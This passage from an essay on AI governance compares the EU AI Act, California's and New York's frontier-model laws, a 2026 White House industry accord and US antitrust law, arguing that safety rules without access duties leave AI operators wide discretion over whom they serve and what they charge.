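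The EU's AI Act mainly covers safety and fundamental rights. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and give companies that build on the models enough information to understand their limits. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act classifies systems that help public authorities judge eligibility for benefits as high-risk. Unlike the Nevada claimant, a European claimant would probably have a right under these rules to learn that the office had used AI and to get an explanation of its part in the decision. But an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act doesn't require an operator to sell to anyone or to charge a fair price, and it exempts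 systems used only for military purposes.

Recent American state laws also concentrate on safety. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing employees who warn about such dangers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar aims. Neither law would have helped Windsurf or limited a benefits office's fee. California's law includes a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but building it depends on state funding.

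The White House accord of September 29, 2026, has even less legal force. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor might discover things the public would otherwise never learn. But the accord is voluntary, like the companies' own policies, and a customer can't sue over a breach. It covers safety but not access or prices.

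In the United States, complaints about the abuse of position therefore fall mostly to antitrust law. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that antitrust cases come after the harm, take years and usually deal with one company at a time, and that courts have narrowed many of the relevant doctrines over the past four decades. Windsurf, by comparison, had five days to respond. States could act sooner, as California did in 2018 when it passed a law requiring internet providers to treat traffic equally, and Nie and her colleagues suggest that state utility commissions could oversee cloud companies.

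Imposing safety duties on operators without access duties can increase their discretion over whom they serve. A developer that faces penalties or bad publicity over misuse has a reason to refuse customers it considers risky, and safety laws alone do not entitle a refused hospital or start-up to an explanation.
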